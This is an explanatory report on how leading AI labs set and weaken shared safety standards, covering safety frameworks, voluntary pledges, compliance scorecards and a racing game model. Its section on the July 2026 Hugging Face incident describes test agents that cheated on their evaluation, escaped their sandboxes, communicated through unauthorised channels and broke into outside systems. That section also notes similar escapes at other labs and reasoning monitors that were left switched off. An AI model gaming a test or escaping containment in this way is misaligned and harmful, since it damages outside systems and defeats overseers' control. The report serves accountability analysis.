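# Responsibility of Leading AI Labs for Weak Industry Safety Standards

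## Who sets the shared safety standards for AI

A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but also Meta, xAI and Microsoft, build the world's most capable AI models. They also largely decide what counts as normal caution, such as which dangers to test for before releasing a model and when to hold one back. Legislators and judges came to the subject late and have mostly started from practices the companies had already adopted. When a practice that all the companies share is too weak, it is unclear whether anyone can hold them responsible for it, and whether having followed common practice excuses each company or counts against the whole group.

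### The basic terms

These companies are the leading labs, the few that build the most capable models and whose practices others copy. The group has no clear boundary, and one could argue for including Amazon or Nvidia (which mainly sells chips), since both have joined several of the industry's joint pledges. A smaller developer is a company or group that builds AI models but has little influence over what the industry treats as normal.

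A shared safety standard is a safety practice that several developers have promised, adopted or come to treat as normal. It can be a formal technical document or an unwritten habit, such as testing models for a few weeks before release. A shortfall occurs when such a standard is missing or too weak, or when companies don't follow it or loosen it because it is inconvenient.

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose a lab promises to test every model for its ability to break into computer networks, but skips the test to meet a launch date, and the model then wrecks a hospital's records. The lab is responsible in two senses: people can rightly blame it, and it now has a duty to put the failure right. It is accountable only if somebody, such as a regulator, can demand an explanation and impose consequences. It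 is liable if the law requires it to pay for the hospital's loss or face a penalty. If the lab skips the test and, by luck, nothing happens, people can still blame it for breaking its promise, but there is no loss to pay for, and there is no accountability if nobody has the power to ask about the test. Most of the industry's safety promises began in roughly this position, where people could blame a lab for breaking its promise but nobody could make it explain itself.

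### From one lab's policy to an industry norm

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a private practice turning into a norm. In these published policies, developers state which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic published an early and influential one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached the third level if, for instance, it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what a person could manage with a search engine or a textbook. Although no law required it to, Anthropic committed to having safeguards ready for each level and to pausing if they were not.

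Rivals followed within months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of danger, and OpenAI promised to deploy only those that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework built around "Critical Capability Levels". The names and cut-off points differed, but each framework listed severe dangers, set a level of ability at which each becomes serious, and included a promise about what the company would do at that level. The frameworks also shared a weakness, which was that each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them.

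Governments then took up the idea. In October 2023, about a month after Anthropic published its policy, the British government published a good-practice guide for AI developers. Its first item was "responsible capability scaling", a term close to Anthropic's "responsible scaling". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around that date, and xAI published a draft. By April 2025 the leading labs' trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, had begun a series of technical reports on how such frameworks should work.

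In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for the makers of general AI models. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a "Safety and Security Framework". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and explain in it how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California's legislators therefore based part of a legal duty on what the companies agree on among themselves, and the weaker that agreement is, the less this part of the duty requires companies to explain.

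Courts come last in setting safety standards, and they have only just begun. When judges and juries decide whether a company was careless, they consider what companies in its industry usually do, so a framework that most labs have adopted can become evidence of what a careful lab would have done. A company's statutory duties can also matter in a case. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian computer-fraud statute, and they cite the Transparency Act to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by showing that its system acted autonomously.

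Anthropic's document may not have caused all the later ones, even though it came before them. A research non-profit now called METR was promoting the same idea in 2023, and officials in several countries were looking for something similar. But the later documents kept the early document's basic structure and mostly kept its weakness, which is that the developer does most of the judging of its own models.

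### The early pledges and the Frontier Model Forum

The first big joint pledge predates all of these frameworks. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House under President Joe Biden. Officials negotiated the text with the companies and published it. The commitments included having internal and external testers attack the models to find dangerous behaviour before release, protecting the models from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024.

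The commitments that concerned particular models covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. One of the eight commitments was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.

According to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 to pool their expertise and support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

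The Forum is a non-profit whose membership rules affect who gets to shape a standard. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models (the most capable ones of the day) at scale, a record of safety work, and a willingness to contribute. A smaller developer without those resources therefore cannot join, even if it has excellent ideas about safety. The members' representatives are also not mainly laboratory scientists. Those listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) include Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, and Meta's director of AI policy and governance.

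The Forum calls itself "industry-supported" and gets its money from its member companies. A separate AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers, started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists. Besides its reports on safety frameworks, the Forum lists rounds of research grants and a March 2025 agreement among members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not license developers and cannot fine members that ignore its reports.

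The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in a much wider group. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, brokered and published the text. The sixteen signatories, based in places as far apart as California, Abu Dhabi, Seoul and Beijing, were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. As written, the commitments were the strongest of the early pledges. Each company promised to name the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company set its own thresholds, there was no penalty for breaking the promise, and some companies have kept it better than others.

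### The White House accord

The most recent American pledge has fewer but more senior signatories. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump wants the government to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. Some outlets call the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

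By most accounts the text came from the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identified his neighbour at the table as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent a draft round before the executives met Trump for lunch. Politico's reporters heard much the same from five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom added that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the wording. All these sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two newsrooms reached the same account separately. If this account is right, one of the six companies now bound by the pledge (morally, at least) drafted it, and the pledge went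 from dinner conversation to signature in about a week.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the Forum's six members, did not sign the accord, although Stan noted that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch. xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but were not Forum members at the end of 2025.

The signatories made four commitments, which they call layers of controls and audits, at first without dates. The dates followed on 3 December 2026, after the companies met a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The December list of companies names SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI.

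| Commitment of September 2026 | What the companies promised in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
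| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this | Aim to hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Mascellino noted that in the preceding months Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and reached outside systems.

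The accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The December dates have done little to change this. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes them as binding deadlines but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan treated the pledges as still voluntary, which seems more accurate because the deadlines carry no consequence. The companies have also set no date by which the auditors must finish their work, and they promised only to "aim" for a meeting of the board committees.

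*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", presumably by the company that designed them. A signatory could therefore comply faithfully and pass the audit with weak controls, as long as they worked as designed. Only a common minimum standard would close that gap. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but they would then be setting that minimum themselves.

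The companies also wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This reads like an acceptance of responsibility, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, took it that way, but it covers only each company's own models. It leaves nobody responsible for the quality of the standard that the companies write together. Huang told reporters on the same day that the developers were "moving together as one", as Duball reported.

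Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that day, and it has already begun to spread beyond the six signatories, much as safety frameworks once spread from the labs that invented them. In November 2026 the accounting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which advises company boards in general.

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, launched a second set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles, on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the foundation ran confidential talks afterwards that led to the principles. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they include the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be safe,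 honest and transparent by design. It would be hard to show that a company had broken principles this general. LaCasse called the companies signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) is more careful, saying that participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere "contributed" to the principles, which do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

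### Where the influence comes from

None of these companies has a legal right to set rules for the others. Their influence starts with computing power. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a company that can afford them discovers new abilities and dangers before anyone else. It can test a model months before outsiders know the model exists. Companies also need computing power to join the Forum, where they discuss standards, because it admits only firms with the resources to work at that scale.

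Many of the people who know how to test AI models work for the companies that build them, and outside researchers often depend on those companies for access. Officials are aware that they lack this expertise. When Trump defended self-policing in September, he told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come and get into the models because they were so complex, Duball reported. That difficulty could justify training more inspectors just as well as it could justify leaving standards to the labs.

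The leading labs also have direct access to government. Zuckerberg's seat next to the Speaker of the House is one example. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials were negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models with AI companies in July 2026. By September the White House had a framework for reviewing such models but had not published it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big companies had read it, while open-source developers, who release their models for others to use and modify, had largely missed the preview. A smaller developer who has not seen the framework cannot object to a rule or prepare for it until the larger companies have already given their views.

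Publishing first also gives a lab influence over later standards. Companies facing a deadline to produce a safety framework will look at existing ones, and so will officials writing laws about them. Whoever wrote the first version has already chosen the vocabulary and, less visibly, what to leave out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have this influence on a larger scale, since they plan to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

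## How the standards fall short

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that will start from existing standards. These fall short in several ways, and who deserves the blame depends on the shortcoming.

When no standard covers a danger, no company has broken a promise, so critics can only blame those who could have made a rule and didn't. These are usually the leading labs, which see new dangers first, and the governments that left the matter to them. When a standard exists but is too weak, a company can follow it faithfully and still do harm. Critics will then naturally blame whoever wrote the standard and any company that relied on it while knowing it was too weak. If the standard is adequate and one company breaks it, that company is to blame and its rivals generally are not. Blame is hardest to place when several companies loosen a standard at about the same time.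 Each can be held responsible for its own decision, but each can also blame the others, and a critic might reasonably blame the whole group or the company that moved first.

In practice these four kinds of shortfall overlap. It is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, because the company can always argue about what the promise meant. A company that deletes a limit before its model crosses it has loosened the standard rather than breached it, even if the result for everyone else is the same.

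### Missing and weak standards

The most detailed evidence on what the safety frameworks lack comes from SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them. A framework that did not mention a practice scored 0% on it, and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

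Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a smaller developer, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are so low partly because the criteria are demanding. The researchers call them aspirational and acknowledge that AI companies have had far less time than airlines or power stations to learn how to manage risk.

Their "peer ceiling" avoids this problem by comparing the companies with one another. A framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. A company can hardly call a promise premature or impossible when a rival has already made it in writing. Companies could therefore close most of this gap by copying each other, and each can fairly be blamed for its own share. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Anthropic,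 for instance, describes a senior officer responsible for its scaling policy, but eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk.

On some criteria, no company has an adequate provision for others to copy. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of danger it isn't already looking for. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Companies may lack a process for discovering new dangers partly because they don't know how to create one. Lack of knowledge doesn't excuse the missing promise to outside evaluators, which would only require a company to give up some control over its publicity.

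The scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a company with careful habits and a short framework would score worse than one that promised a lot and did little. The researchers checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

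### Broken promises

The clearest breaches are of promises with deadlines, such as the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), the watchdog group that tracked the original sixteen signatories found that most, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise by then.

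The number of signatories later grew to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had still published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling and colleagues name only six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which signed at Seoul, are on neither their list of companies that published nor their list of those that did not, which would explain the difference. By either count, the leading labs all eventually published something, and the companies that never did were mostly smaller.

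Labs do not always follow the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to share such results.

The American pledges of 2023 had no deadline and much looser wording, so compliance is harder to judge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories.

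The worst results concerned the protection of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The average was very low, though the paper gives it as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to disclose how, and there are sensible reasons to keep security measures secret. A low score may therefore reflect a broken promise, secrecy, or both, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

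Some of the high scores are doubtful. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they passed without doing anything. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undercut it.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%) before the whole team resolved the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledges. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to count as "advancing privacy". If two careful readers with the same evidence often can't agree on whether a company kept a pledge, a court or regulator would have trouble too. The officials and companies who negotiated the wording share the blame for that.

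An outside check on compliance would settle some of these doubts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for one because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had by then promised to commission such reviews. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic limited its review to whether it had followed its procedures, so the reviewer would not assess whether the procedures worked.

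### Loosened pledges

The strongest part of the early safety frameworks was the labs' promise to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped that promise, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Some now made pausing depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it had made in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The same four companies had also once banned military uses of their models and had gradually given up those bans since 2024.

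The index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI, the Future of Life Institute lists two D+ grades, one D and six failures.

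Axios also raised the objection that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven, gave dire warnings at a United Nations conference the same week. Mistral complained that the method penalises open models. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades, since each reviewer decided how much weight the evidence deserved. The institute publishes only average grades, so readers cannot see how far the seven disagreed. But the finding about pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' outlook, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. Stelling and colleagues, using a different method, also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

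The three scoring exercises give the six leading labs these results.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | 2023 White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80.0% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83.3% | C |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the White House pledges) | 20% | 76.7% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 66.7% | Fourth of nine |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73.3% | Not rated |
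| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead every column, but the raters disagree about who comes next. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas the AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored only what a framework commits a company to do, and they found that Meta's was more explicit about how harm might occur, while Google DeepMind's had more escape clauses. Raters who also count safety research and published test results favour Google DeepMind. A ranking of companies by responsibility therefore depends a good deal on how the rater weighs promises against other work.

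A company's grade can also rise while its promises get weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76 on a scale where a C is worth 2. In 2026 the scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, so small differences mean little. But because the overall grade is an average, a lab that loses points for abandoning a pledge to stop can regain them through better testing or more disclosure, and the loss won't be visible in the grade.

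A company may have good reason to revise a threshold, such as learning that it was in the wrong place. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of changes with the reasons for each, because without one outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its standards. xAI's draft framework, for example, contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had a good reason to remove them, but someone who read only the final version wouldn't know that they had existed or that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

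*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers a less accusing account of how standards slip. The term comes from a study of the 1986 Challenger disaster and describes a gradual process in which people break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and they come to regard the breach as normal. Nobody has to be wicked, or even careless by the standards of the workplace. The paper contrasts this with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knowingly trades safety for profit.

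The Challenger disaster is the classic example. Engineers had recorded erosion in the booster rockets' seals on earlier shuttle flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in freezing weather, but their managers and NASA went ahead. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and those urging caution had to show that the launch was unsafe.

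Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had become used to handling small faults with informal workarounds, and information about the hazards never reached the people who could have acted on it. Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus, modified its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It gave the 737 MAX's flight software more authority in a series of changes that each looked acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

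From these cases Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, organisations so divided that warnings aren't passed on, and overseers who lose their independence. They find all four at the leading AI labs. They argue by analogy from three disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases can show how drift leads to disaster but not how often, because there are no inquiries into companies that drifted without a disaster. However, the paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to the three cases.

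The idea of drift fits some shortfalls better than others. A lab that deletes a pause pledge from a published policy has made a deliberate decision, and somebody approved it. The next section covers the competitive reasons for such decisions. Drift better describes changes in unwritten habits, such as how seriously staff take a strange test result. It is harder to find one person to blame for these changes, and more useful to ask who had a duty to build an organisation that would notice them.

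### The Hugging Face incident

All four kinds of shortfall bear on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each step. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. OpenAI traced the behaviour mainly to the agents' attempts to cheat on the test.

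OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, a team inside the company noticed that an agent was using the unauthorised channel and that some agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not have to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its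 own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's security team made repairs and the tests resumed, as the company believed it had fixed the problem. Within days, the agents had found another way to communicate.

OpenAI admitted that the people leading the July response did not know how the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen it in May. It also admitted that it had not applied the protections of its public products to these tests. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on the tests involved. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors with knowledge of what had happened. But if it is even roughly right, OpenAI already had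 most of the means to prevent the break-in and was not using them.

A more serious allegation came out on 29 September, the day the White House accord was signed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who had emailed senior executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The newspaper had seen messages, but the two employees were anonymous. If the account is accurate, particular executives received a warning and decided to carry on, as the people in charge did when engineers warned of a danger the night before the Challenger launch. That would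 make it easier to say who was responsible than if the failure had come from gradual drift.

Outside scrutiny of the incident was limited. OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, which METR praised as an excellent precedent. The two groups identified roughly 700 agents that had taken part in the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the missed warnings of May and June. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, the American senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing, and new evidence that the agents' campaign was more extensive than OpenAI had disclosed.

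No shared standard specified how a lab should contain a model while testing it. The 2023 White House pledges treat testing as a safeguard for finding dangers before release, and none of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from them concerns containing the model. The Seoul commitments come closest. They call for companies to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". That covers the months in question in general terms, but it gives no guidance on how to isolate a test or when to stop one.

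Anthropic and Meta had similar escapes during their own tests, so at least three leading labs shared the gap, and some of the blame belongs to the group that writes the industry's standards. OpenAI is still responsible, because some of its staff had seen agents getting out from late May, and it didn't need an industry rule to know that this was dangerous. Outsiders had also seen part of the problem. Using evidence gathered before the break-in, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before their wide internal use instead of afterwards. After the break-in, a former member of OpenAI's board called for more visibility across the industry into how companies use their own AI, Fortune (2026) reported.

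OpenAI had its own standard, the Preparedness Framework, but whether it broke that standard is disputed. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework classes a model as "critical" for cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the Seoul tracker, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the critical level. But he conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not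 answer Fortune's questions about this.

Here a weak standard makes a breach hard to establish. Its ambiguity protects the company that wrote it, so it would be odd to count that ambiguity in OpenAI's favour when deciding whom to blame.

A second charge concerns the lower level, "high", which OpenAI had already assigned to GPT-5.6, one of the models involved. At that level the framework requires safeguards against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when staff use a model heavily inside the company. In February 2026, critics said OpenAI had skipped these safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. The agents in July worked for days, so that defence no longer holds. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not the kind of internal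 use the framework covers, but this looks like the stronger of the two charges.

Since then OpenAI has tightened its practice. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI also suspended some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

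Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its next system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold. The new version could turn what OpenAI learned into firm rules or redefine "critical" so that models like Astra no longer qualify. Outsiders will be able to tell which it does only if OpenAI explains each change.

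OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved some of its work into the groups that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Many security organisations have done the same to bring analysts closer to the engineering. But the old team was responsible for saying when a model had reached a critical threshold, and regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff knew whom to ask if it got the answer wrong.

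## Why competing labs weaken their standards together

The four labs that weakened or dropped their promises to pause didn't need to conspire to do so. A lab that tests strictly releases its models later and loses customers, while much of the benefit of its testing goes to the public and even to its rivals. A writer who posts as Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that a slower lab may lose the investors who would pay for the computing power behind its next model.

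### A race between two labs

A simple game illustrates this incentive. Two labs, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model strictly or laxly before release. The numbers represent how well each lab does, with A's result first.

| | B tests strictly | B tests laxly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests strictly** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A tests laxly** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If lab B tests strictly, lab A gets 6 points from strict testing and 8 from lax testing. If B tests laxly, A gets 2 from strict testing and 4 from lax testing. Lax testing is therefore 2 points better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both test laxly and get 4 each, although they would each get 6 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the labs.

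A penalty of more than 2 points for lax testing makes strict testing each lab's best choice, because the 8 falls below 6 and the 4 falls below 2. If inspectors catch only one lax lab in four, the penalty must exceed 8 to have the same effect. It also has to apply to both labs. If only A faces it, A tests strictly, B doesn't, and A gets 2 while B gets 8. A lab that binds itself to its own safety framework while its rivals remain unbound is in roughly that position.

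A promise can sometimes replace the penalty. Suppose A promises to test strictly if B does and laxly if B doesn't, and B can verify that A will keep its word. Because A will match B, B can no longer get 8. It gets 6 if it tests strictly and 4 if it doesn't, so it tests strictly, and A does too. Verification matters because A would still gain 2 points by secretly cutting its tests once B had committed to strict ones. If B can't check, it has no reason to believe the promise, and both labs go back to lax testing. With more than two labs the arrangement is fragile, since one lab that refuses to join can release all the others from their promises.

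The model treats the choice as happening once, but labs release new AI systems every few months and can retaliate. If A tests laxly once and B responds by testing laxly in every later round, A gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round. Lax testing then benefits A only if A values each round less than half as much as the one before. But a lab that expects the first company to automate AI research to win for good has little reason to care about later rounds.

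Strict testing may also put a lab at less of a disadvantage than the table suggests, because it can improve the lab's reputation. Anthropic came first in the two most recent safety ratings, and in September 2026 it was also beating OpenAI commercially, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Anthropic's caution evidently didn't prevent its commercial success, though it may not have caused it.

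An accident at one lab can harm them all, through new restrictions or a loss of public trust. Suppose lax testing by one lab adds a 10% chance of an accident that makes every lab lose 10 points. The lax lab's expected loss is 1 point, less than the 2 it gains, so it still tests laxly, even though its rival also has an expected loss of 1 point. Fear of an accident would change the lab's choice only if it would lose more than 20 points in one. The table includes only the labs' own gains and losses, so it leaves out harm to the public.

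### Promises that depend on rivals

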